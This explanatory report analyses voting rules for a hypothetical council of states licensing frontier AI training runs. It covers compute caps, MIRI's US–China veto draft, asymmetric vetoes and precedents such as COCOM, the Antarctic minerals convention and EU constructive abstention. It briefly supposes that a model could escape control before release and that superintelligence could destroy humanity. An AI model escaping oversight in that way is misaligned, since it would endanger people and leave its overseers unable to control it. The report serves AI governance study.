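# Voting and veto rules among states for approving frontier AI scale-up

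## What states would vote on and how voting rules differ

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies can train them. Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments decide together how far this training may go. To do this, they would need a voting rule, a procedure for combining their votes into a single yes or no. The rule would determine which states can block a new system, which must accept a decision they voted against, and what happens when members cannot agree.

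No body of states currently has the power to approve frontier AI scale-up. Knowledge of possible voting rules comes from draft AI agreements, theory, laboratory experiments, and organisations that vote on other matters, such as the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

### The scale-up decision

A scale-up decision is a collective decision on whether AI training may exceed the currently permitted size or capability. The cap is the largest training run currently permitted, and the council is the group of states that makes the decision. Typically, a company would want to train a model with, say, four times the computing power the cap allows. Its home government would submit the request and the company's safety evidence to the council before training began. The council could then license that single run or raise the cap for everyone. Raising the cap is the bigger step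 because it also allows the company's rivals to train larger models.

Most proposals state the cap in training compute, the total number of elementary calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to make a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) calls this total a key determinant of what a model can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives an administrative reason for using it. A threshold of around 10^26 FLOP affects only the few companies that can carry out frontier runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Belfield makes this point about national regulators, but it matters even more for a council of governments, which could plausibly judge a few requests a year but not hundreds.

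Compute also has the advantage as a trigger that a developer can estimate it before the run starts, whereas a model's abilities can be observed only once the model exists. Another advantage is that compute requires chips, which inspectors can count. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres.

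Researchers disagree widely about where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft would also require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above a lower, monitored threshold.

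Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so if the council fixes a compute cap in raw FLOP, developers can build stronger models under it every year without a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, prefers "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency. AI companies already use this measure in their own safety frameworks. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI committed to running new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The regime in *The Closing Window* instead restricts research that would undermine the cap, including work on general capabilities and on spreading training across many sites. Both approaches make the council's job harder, because algorithmic ideas can't be counted as chips can.

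### What a yes would have to mean

If the council agrees to permit only systems that are "adequately safe", it would have to define that phrase before states could vote on it. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical American government project rather than a council of states, suggests formal checkpoints at which developers must present an affirmative safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next stage is safe. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the lack of any known danger would not be enough for approval.

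States applying this idea would have to agree in advance which harms count and how small the chance of each must be. They would also have to agree on what evidence is sufficient, but the science on this is limited. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

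States would vote before the system exists, so their evidence would have to come from smaller predecessors, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers. Waiting until after training would still leave risks, because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the model could escape control, before its developer released it. Since approval would rest on a forecast, a careful council might make it conditional, letting the run go only as far as a checkpoint until the developer had shown new test results.

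A council can get such a forecast wrong by approving an unsafe scale-up (a false approval) or by blocking a safe one (a false refusal). If members' votes are at all related to safety, requiring more yes votes will make false approvals rarer and false refusals more common. Much of the dispute over voting rules is about which mistake is worse and whether votes would be related to safety.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

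International proposals to control compute were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and have moved little since. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes reports, and the dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion. Neither has a licensing role. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds the same pattern in earlier efforts, where companies and civil society take part but states keep the decisive say and commit themselves only to soft law, which does not legally bind them.

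*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, is the closest any group of governments has come to proposing a council. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states and the President of the European Commission signed it on 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly opened, but neither the United States nor China did. It urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states would not in itself give them a vote. On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

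Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a slightly more formal arrangement with less ambitious aims. Speaking to the General Assembly on 26 September, Balakrishnan named a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards as one option to explore. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions for later cooperation, as the UN's climate convention did. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes the minister as saying that "it is too late to call for a halt", given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Balakrishnan envisaged an institution that would set common technical standards, much as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications.

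On the same day, China and the United States announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The announcement dealt with communication and set no limits on training.

Two later initiatives also leave decisions with national governments. On 9 November six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a shared repository of results, with oversight by "competent national authorities". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's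 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails, none of which sets a cap or calls for a vote. Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

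Even this may be hard to get. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek report of 4 December on a Politico analysis, described Britain's first task as winning consensus on technical standards despite American reservations. In September, Stan (2026) had already reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that, according to a White House official, Washington would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies. Because the G20 customarily works by consensus, one large member can keep such a body out of its agreements, in effect exercising a veto before any council exists.

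### Five choices inside one rule

A voting rule involves five choices, and "majority" or "unanimity" specifies only one of them. A hypothetical council of five states, with illustrative numbers, shows what the other four do. States A and B can each train frontier systems alone. State C controls part of the supply of advanced chips. D and E have neither frontier developers nor chips, but an AI disaster would affect them too. The current cap on training runs is 10^27 FLOP, and A asks permission for a run four times that size.

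The first choice is which states sit on the council. A council of only A and B would include everyone able to break the cap but exclude most of those whom a mistake would harm. Balakrishnan argued that a durable arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models. A council can also divide its members into groups that vote separately. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, divides its council into chambers, and some decisions need a majority in each chamber as well as two-thirds overall. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that relies partly on conversations with language models, covers this and many similar arrangements.

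Voting rules also differ in how they distribute votes. Each state may have one vote, or the council may use weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes. At ITER, the international fusion project, votes depend on contributions, so the European Union has about 45% and no other member has more than about 10%. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, weighted votes by how much each member used the system.

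The third choice is the share of votes needed to pass a proposal. Under unanimity, every member must vote for it. Consensus is slightly looser because a proposal passes if no member formally objects, so a doubtful state can stay silent. A qualified majority rule sets the required share above one half but below all of the votes. The required share determines the size of the smallest group that can stop a proposal by withholding its votes, called the smallest blocking minority. With n equal votes and q needed to pass, that size is n − q + 1.

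| Rule in the five-member council | Yes votes needed | Smallest blocking minority | Who can block A's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | B, C, D or E alone |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | Any two of B, C, D and E |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | Any three of B, C, D and E |

Under unanimity, each member has a veto, meaning it can stop a proposal alone. Political scientists call such a member a veto player. E, which has no AI industry, can block A's run just as B can. Under a four-of-five rule, B, A's only direct competitor, can no longer block the run alone, because it goes ahead if C, D and E side with A. D and E can still block a proposal together, so two states that cannot train a frontier system can hold back the two that can. Under a three-of-five rule, A needs only two partners, and if A and B both want a larger run, they need only one of the other three. The five members can vote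 yes or no in 32 combinations. A proposal passes in 1 of these under unanimity, 6 under four of five and 16 under three of five.

Whether a state can block a decision alone depends on both its voting weight and the share of votes required for approval. The IMF requires 85% of votes to change its members' quotas, and the United States holds more than 15%, so it has a veto even though no clause grants it one by name.

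The remaining two choices get less attention, but they may matter most for AI. One is the default outcome, which is what happens if the council fails to decide. If the council requires unanimity and the cap stays in force until members change it, B can keep the cap at 10^27 by voting no. If the cap instead lapses after a year unless members renew it, the council still requires unanimity, but B can end the cap by voting no, and both A and B may then train whatever they like. A veto preserves the default, so whether it makes the world more cautious depends on what the default is.

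Voting rules also differ in whether raising and lowering the cap require the same share of votes. A five-member council could require all five votes to raise the cap but only three to lower it. That would be one form of asymmetric veto, under which any member can block a scale-up but none can force one. If both changes required unanimity, a cap that proved too high would be as hard to correct as one that proved too low. A single member could block a reduction even after the other four had seen evidence of danger.

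### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock on the economics of constitutions, gives the standard account of what share of members should have to agree. Let k be the number of members who must agree. Each member's expected harm from decisions the others impose on it, E(k), falls as k rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree. The burden of reaching agreement, D(k), rises with k, and it climbs steeply near unanimity because each remaining holdout can then demand concessions. The best rule is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k).

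In an example with invented figures for the five-member council, the harm from being outvoted (E) is 6 when three votes suffice, 2 when four do and 0 when all five must agree. The burden of negotiating (D) is 1, 2 and 7 respectively. The totals are 7, 4 and 7, so requiring four of five votes gives the lowest total. If E is tripled, as it might be for a technology that could cause a catastrophe, the totals become 19, 8 and 7, and unanimity gives the lowest total even though D is unchanged.

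The model depends on assumptions that hold less well for AI. E falls to zero under unanimity only if each state can recognise a proposal that would harm it, but a state may sincerely vote for a training run that later harms everyone, including itself. Unanimity also protects members only against change. If the default is a cap that blocks a safe and useful system, the states that lose out cannot use their veto to lift it, and their loss should count against unanimity. The model also leaves out harm to states outside the council.

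In 2014, Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied similar reasoning to international organisations, using the terms "decision costs" and "exploitation costs". According to Forethought's summary, they expect groups of similar states to accept weaker rules, since a majority of similar states is less likely to want something that hurts the rest. They expect the same of patient states, presumably because a state that loses today can look forward to winning later. The invented council would probably favour a strict rule on grounds of similarity, because A and E have very little in common. The effect of patience is less clear, since one false approval could leave no later vote in which to recover the loss. Unanimity also makes it easier to get states to join, because no member risks being outvoted, but it makes it harder for the organisation to act afterwards.

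Existing intergovernmental organisations use different voting rules. Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton compiled data on roughly 300 such organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary, about 45% use majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. These shares don't capture variation within organisations, which often apply different rules to different bodies and subjects. The EU's Council, for example, decides many questions by qualified majority but requires unanimity on tax and security.

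Technical unions turned to majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when unanimity had become impractical. States tolerated it because these bodies had narrow powers and their delegates were often technical experts, who were more willing than diplomats to accept losing a vote. Blake and Payton found that unanimity rules were more common in small organisations and in those concerned with security. A scale-up council would resemble a technical union in some ways, since it would review FLOP counts and safety cases. But it would probably be small, and its members would be voting on a technology that several of them regard as a foundation of national power.

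## The case for requiring every major power's consent

Some researchers would require every major power to agree before any large scale-up could go ahead, which would be a form of asymmetric veto. The most detailed proposal, from MIRI researchers, would give the veto to the United States and China.

The argument is that every major power could suffer if the council made a mistake, so each should have to consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and its premise is that such a system would threaten every country no matter which one built it. If so, a training run in California endangers people in Shanghai, and the Chinese government has a fair claim to a say in it. Majority voting would let some states accept the risk for others without their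 consent, which a veto would prevent.

This argument supports a wider veto than MIRI proposes. People in Brazil would be in just as much danger, so Brazil should have a veto too. The MIRI researchers keep the number of vetoes small for practical reasons. They want rule changes to require the agreement of as few governments as possible, and they consider the United States and China the two states without which an agreement would be pointless.

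Supporters also argue that no great power would join a body that could overrule it, which is why the permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto. The MIRI researchers expect powerful states to join only if doing so serves their security and economic interests. If a majority approved a Chinese training run that Washington considered dangerous, the United States could leave, and the cap would have little effect. A veto would let it block the run and remain a member.

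But an asymmetric veto still lets other states overrule a great power by blocking its training runs. If China could block an American run, the United States would lose sole control over that decision but gain the same power over Chinese runs. That exchange is worth more to whichever country is behind, because it can hold back the leader and loses less by being held back itself. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. An American government would accept this only if it feared a catastrophe more than it valued the lead.

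The remaining argument is that a council can reconsider a refusal but can't undo a catastrophe. Suppose a member can approve a run now or refuse it for a year, and that a year of research would reveal whether the run is safe. Let p be the chance that it is unsafe, L the loss if an unsafe run goes ahead, and b the benefit of using a safe system for one year. Refusing avoids an expected loss of pL and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p)b, so it is the better choice when

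pL > (1 − p)b.

If a scale-up has, for example, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, refusing it is better whenever the harm from the catastrophe would be more than 99 times one year's benefit from the scale-up. A disaster that killed a large share of humanity would easily meet that condition.

However, the result depends on the refusal lasting only a year. If the council never reconsidered, the members would lose the system's entire future benefit. If that were 50 times the annual benefit, the harm from the catastrophe would have to exceed 4,950 times the annual benefit to justify refusing. Waiting is also less valuable if nobody learns anything from a year of research. The case for the veto is therefore strongest when a refusal leads to useful evidence and the members then act on it.

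### How the MIRI draft distributes vetoes

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025. Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. They may add members later, and they can invite selected states to join their discussions without a vote. The Council appoints a Director-General for four years to lead the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists that sits below the Council.

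The Council makes every "proactive" decision by consensus, so a proposal fails unless both member governments agree. These decisions cover the budget, overall policy and amendments to the agreement. The technical body handles most of the routine work, including proposing new compute thresholds and keeping a list of permitted training methods. Any decision it makes can stand until either government vetoes it.

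Article IV sorts training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report to the technical body, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption and neither Council member vetoes it |

The draft also bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP.

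Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. France must report the run before it starts and give the technical body an estimate of the compute and access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only permitted methods. Both must approve in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. Article IV lists no required grounds for refusal. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. France has no matching right to inspect and refuse American runs.

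It makes sense to leave training runs of about 10^22 operations to inspectors, because they are too common for a council of governments to judge each one. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many operations in roughly a week. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter May 2026 account of the agreement, compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

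The draft's ban already covers frontier scale-up, so the inspectors' veto doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the draft's limit. To exceed the limit, states would have to change the threshold or grant an exemption, and either Council member could block either step.

An earlier MIRI draft had no such veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by other governments. Each state would have one vote, and a majority would decide most questions. Ten members made a quorum, so six could have changed the cap even if the United States and China both voted against it. Runs between 10^22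 and 10^24 FLOP could also go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, unless it extended the deadline.

The commentary on that draft noted that governments might be unwilling to give an international organisation so much authority. It suggested instead an agreement between the United States and China, under which each would give up less autonomy. The November draft proposed such an agreement and replaced approval by silence with written approval.

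MIRI has kept the veto since then. The 2026 summary describes the same consensus rule, pair of inspectors and limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference on 15 July 2026, and its abstract still describes a halt led by the two countries.

### How one member could end an emergency limit

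Under the MIRI draft's emergency rule, a veto can restore a less cautious limit. Article III allows the Director-General to change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Suppose tests show that models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can help people build biological weapons, and the Director-General lowers the ban from 10^24 to 10^23. China wants to keep the lower limit, but the United States has companies training in that range and vetoes it. On day 31 the limit goes back to 10^24. Article III doesn't specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same emergency change again.

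The veto could similarly favour continuing a run once it has started. Before training starts, one inspector's refusal is enough to prevent it. During training, the draft relies on the technical body to order a pause, but each Council member can veto that body's decisions. Read literally, the draft lets the country hosting a run veto an order to pause it.

The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where a state suspects cheating, so a Council member could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to monitor compliance. It also allows any party to act against a prohibited project without the Council's prior approval, starting with measures such as sanctions and using force only as a last resort.

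Blocking a lower limit would do more harm if algorithms kept improving. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the Council would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and either member could block each cut. The draft restricts research on more efficient algorithms partly to slow this improvement, but either country could also veto an extension of those restrictions.

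Requiring unanimity to loosen the cap but only a majority to tighten it would avoid much of this problem. Neither MIRI draft contains such a rule. The options would compare as follows in the five-member council from the previous section.

| Rule | To raise the cap | To lower the cap | What one objector can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus for both | No objections | No objections | Either change |
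| Majority for both | Three votes | Three votes | Neither change |
| Unanimity to loosen, majority to tighten | Five votes | Three votes | An increase only |

This rule wouldn't make it easier to tighten the cap in a council of two, because a majority would still require both members. The United States and China would have to let either country tighten the cap alone, which might tempt whichever was behind to keep tightening it. If a third member joined, any two could tighten the cap together, but the United States or China could then be bound by a lower limit it had voted against. A government that insisted on never being outvoted would reject that arrangement, even though the rule protected it from unwanted scale-ups.

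The rule also makes cuts to the cap hard to reverse. Suppose three of the five states lower the cap from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP after an alarming test, and the test turns out to be faulty. Any one state can now keep the cap at 10^26 by vetoing an increase, so governments might hesitate to vote for a precaution they could not reverse. The council could reduce the problem by making each cut expire after, say, a year unless a majority renewed it. Members could then act on early evidence without making a permanent commitment, and no single member could end the precaution.

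### COCOM and the Antarctic minerals convention

For more than four decades, Western governments used a veto to control exports of military technology. They set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949, and its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. COCOM kept lists of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet Union and other communist states. A government that wanted an exception for a sale had to ask the others, and any of them could refuse, but none could make another member sell.

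The veto could hold back trade for years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States adopted a policy of refusing exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union and kept it until 1989, although some of its allies wanted the business. But members also needed unanimity to add goods to the lists, so one objection left a new technology uncontrolled, just as one objector could keep the cap too high under the MIRI draft.

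COCOM's best-known failure involved a sale its members never had the chance to veto. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controllers. The machines could shape submarine propellers, but the exporters had described them to their own governments as simpler equipment they were free to sell. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to COCOM in 1985, and the affair became public in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines, though others pointed out that Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. In 1988 Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies.

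COCOM left enforcement to each member's own officials, so a false description was enough to get around the veto. The MIRI draft is much stricter, because it would put foreign inspectors in the data centre and have states track the chips. It would need to be stricter because a developer can train a model in a few months. COCOM received its tip about three years after the first machines arrived, and a warning that late would come after the AI system existed.

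COCOM's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each government decide its own exports, with no veto for the others. COCOM's members had mostly been allies, and they gave up the veto once they no longer had a common adversary. Under a consent rule for AI, the United States and China would be using their vetoes against each other, so they would need to fear AI itself enough to keep the rule in place.

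The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, adopted in Wellington on 2 June 1988, is a closer parallel in one respect, because its members would have been restraining themselves. It would have kept every area of Antarctica closed to mineral exploration and development until a commission of member states agreed by consensus to open it. Article 22 defined consensus as the absence of a formal objection, so a single state could have kept an area closed.

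The convention used a looser rule for individual projects. Once the commission had opened an area, a smaller committee would decide by a two-thirds majority whether to approve a company's plans. An AI council could likewise require consensus to raise the cap but only a qualified majority to license each run below it. The MIRI draft instead has a veto at both stages.

The convention never entered into force. Environmental campaigners feared that a procedure for approving mines would eventually lead to mining. In May 1989 Australia announced that it would not sign, and France also turned against the convention. Both countries claimed Antarctic territory, and the convention could not take effect without the states that did. Governments instead negotiated the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. They signed it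 in Madrid on 4 October 1991, and it entered into force in 1998.

The commission never met, so nobody knows whether its members would have used their vetoes well. The episode does show that a veto may not satisfy people who want an activity stopped. Australia would have had the power to keep areas closed, but it preferred a ban that did not depend on how future governments voted.

### Getting out of a pause

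Critics of the MIRI draft object that it explains how to stop AI scale-up but not how to resume it. The ban has no end date, and either the United States or China can keep it in place. Even if researchers found a way to make larger systems safe, either government could still block them for political or commercial reasons.

The disagreement is partly about how long any agreement could last. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a slowdown led by the American and Chinese governments, which in its scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* gives the main argument against stopping completely, which is that treaties don't last forever. The START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, collapsed after about thirty years. If an AI agreement did too, the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions, so it might be safer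 to develop superintelligence while the two countries were still cooperating.

According to the same summary, a full stop looks better to people who expect a US–China deal to hold and who doubt that training more capable AI early in the deal would help. Those who favour a slowdown hope that stronger but still controllable systems could speed up safety research. The MIRI researchers doubt this, because such systems might already be hard to control or might not solve the problem quickly enough. The AI Futures Project considers a full stop a serious option that might be better than its own plan.

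The MIRI researchers reply that they don't want a permanent ban. Their report suggests that states might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed on methods for controlling superintelligence. States might also want strong protection against misuse, and a closely monitored international project to carry out further development. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance, whose members often plan for peace before the fighting ends, as the Allies did when they designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods. The halt is meant to allow time to solve the problems that would otherwise require it to continue.

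This answers the charge that the researchers have no exit in mind, but it doesn't remove the veto. The conditions appear in the report's description of the agreement, not in the articles states would sign. Article XIV requires a review conference every three years, but only the Council can amend the agreement, and only by consensus. China could accept that every condition had been met and still vote no. Leaving the agreement wouldn't help the United States resume training either, because Article XV requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large AI chip clusters.

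The Madrid Protocol has a more definite procedure for lifting its ban on Antarctic mining. Until 2048, all the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, the states with voting rights, must agree. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt a change without unanimity. The change takes effect only if three-quarters of the consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 that had that status in 1991. Mining also stays illegal until a binding system to regulate it is in force. If an adopted change doesn't take effect within three years, any party may announce its withdrawal and leave two years later.

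An AI agreement could borrow the fixed review date, with a much shorter wait, and the requirement to have safeguards in place first. The right to withdraw would be more dangerous, since the race could restart if either the United States or China left. A council might instead lower the voting requirement over time. With five members, for instance, it could require all five votes to raise the cap for the first six years and four votes after that. This would stop one state from prolonging the pause forever, but some major powers might refuse to join because they would eventually lose their veto.

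## The case for unanimity with exceptions

A council could keep unanimity as its rule but make it harder for a single objection to stop everyone else. Some international organisations let a state with doubts stand aside while the others act, and one has ignored the objection of a state accused of breaking the organisation's rules. In both cases, members keep their veto over most decisions.

Musumeci, writing about neutral Malta, defends unanimity in EU foreign policy as a "stop button" that a state can press before the EU commits itself. But governments press it for different reasons. One may believe a policy is disastrous, while another doesn't want to pay for it or be seen endorsing it, but would be content for the others to go ahead. Unanimity gives both objections the same force. The case for exceptions is that if reluctant governments can stand aside, they will save their vetoes for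 decisions they fear.

### Constructive abstention in the European Union

The EU takes most foreign-policy decisions by unanimity. An ordinary abstention doesn't block a decision, but the abstaining state still has to carry it out. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union also allows constructive abstention, in which a government adds a formal declaration to its abstention. It then doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU. EUR-Lex's *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)* gives the example of a proposal to condemn a country outside the EU.

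The abstaining state must also avoid any action likely to conflict with or impede the EU's action, and the other members must respect its position. For example, if the EU sends police officers abroad, an abstaining member need not send any of its own, but it shouldn't obstruct other members' officers on their way there.

The decision fails if the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members, that means at least nine states. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together have more than half the population, but they are too few to block a decision by abstaining. The nine smallest members are enough states, but they have less than 5% of the population.

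Cyprus used constructive abstention in February 2008, when the EU set up a police and justice mission in Kosovo. Five members, including Cyprus, did not recognise the independence Kosovo declared that month, but the other four voted for the mission. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2023), credits the abstention with overcoming the unanimity requirement. Cyprus still had to help pay for the mission, because the EU budget funds civilian missions. Under Article 41, a constructive abstention exempts a state from contributing only when an operation has military or defence implications.

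That financial exemption mattered more after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 28 February 2022 the EU agreed to spend €450 million on weapons for Ukraine and €50 million on other supplies, such as fuel and protective equipment. The neutral states Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained constructively on the weapons. The fund's rules required them to contribute correspondingly more to non-lethal aid, so abstaining did not save them money. The fund went on to provide €6.1 billion in military support, and in March 2024 the EU added another €5 billion.

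Hungary also abstained on some of these decisions, but from 2023 it blocked further payments. Constructive abstention helps only when the reluctant government is willing to use it. A government that wants to stop a policy, or to get something in return for its consent, can still vote no.

When a government won't abstain, the other members can issue a statement without it, as they did in two recent disputes. European Western Balkans' *EU enlargement* (2025) describes how Hungary vetoed joint conclusions on EU enlargement in December 2025 and the remaining 26 states endorsed a separate text. On 19 March 2026, 25 leaders signed conclusions on Ukraine without Hungary and Slovakia. Neither text relied on Article 31. But governments could not go ahead without a dissenting member when money was involved. European Pravda's *European Council adopts conclusions on Ukraine without Orbán and Fico's signatures*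 (2026) reports that the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was still blocking a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. EU leaders had already agreed that Hungary would not have to help guarantee the loan.

Eleven member states, frustrated with such vetoes, wrote to the EU's foreign-policy chief around the beginning of September 2026, seeking to end them. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026), a commentary on their letter, argues that constructive abstention can't replace a government's right to refuse a common position. Abstaining frees a government from carrying out a policy, but the EU still adopts that policy in its name.

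### Abstention in the Security Council

Permanent members of the UN Security Council can also abstain without blocking a decision, but they still have to obey it. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine of the fifteen members to vote in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means a permanent member blocks any resolution it does not vote for, but from 1946 onwards the Council did not treat abstentions as vetoes.

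South Africa challenged the practice in a case about Namibia, which it still occupied after the UN had ended its right to govern there. In July 1970 the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of the occupation. Britain and the Soviet Union abstained on the request, and South Africa argued that their abstentions made the request invalid.

In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that a permanent member's abstention blocks a Security Council resolution. The Court found that Council presidents and members, including the permanent ones, had long and consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption. A permanent member that wanted to block a resolution had only to vote no. The practice continued unchanged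 after the 1965 Charter amendment enlarged the Council, and UN members generally accepted it. States had therefore softened a unanimity rule through practice, without rewriting it.

Abstaining lets a great power allow a decision it doesn't want to endorse. On 17 November 2025 the UN Security Council authorised an international force for Gaza by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, though either could have vetoed it. Abstaining there doesn't exempt a state from a binding decision, as it can under Article 31, because UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions however they voted.

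EU sanctions work in a similar way. Belgium reportedly abstained when the EU adopted its eighth package against Russia on 6 October 2022, a case Bartoloni (2022) examines. Belgium still had to enforce the package, because the EU imposes economic sanctions through regulations that apply in every member state.

### Consensus minus one

If abstention is the only exception to unanimity, a state that breaks the rules can still veto any response. Consensus minus one prevents this by disregarding the objection of the state the decision concerns. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together Western and communist governments during the Cold War, adopted this rule in Prague in January 1992.

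The Prague Document, published with the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992), allowed the other members to act without a state's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They could issue political declarations or take other political steps that applied outside that state's territory, so they had no right under this rule to send inspectors or troops into a country that refused them.

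They soon used it against Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro, over its part in the war in Bosnia. On 8 July 1992, the day before a summit in Helsinki, CSCE officials suspended Yugoslavia from their meetings. It did not return until November 2000, after Slobodan Milošević fell from power.

The CSCE lost some of its access to the country because of the suspension. In September 1992 it had sent observers to Kosovo and two other regions of Yugoslavia where it feared fighting might break out. The Yugoslav government refused to extend their stay in 1993 unless it got its seat back, and the observers left that summer.

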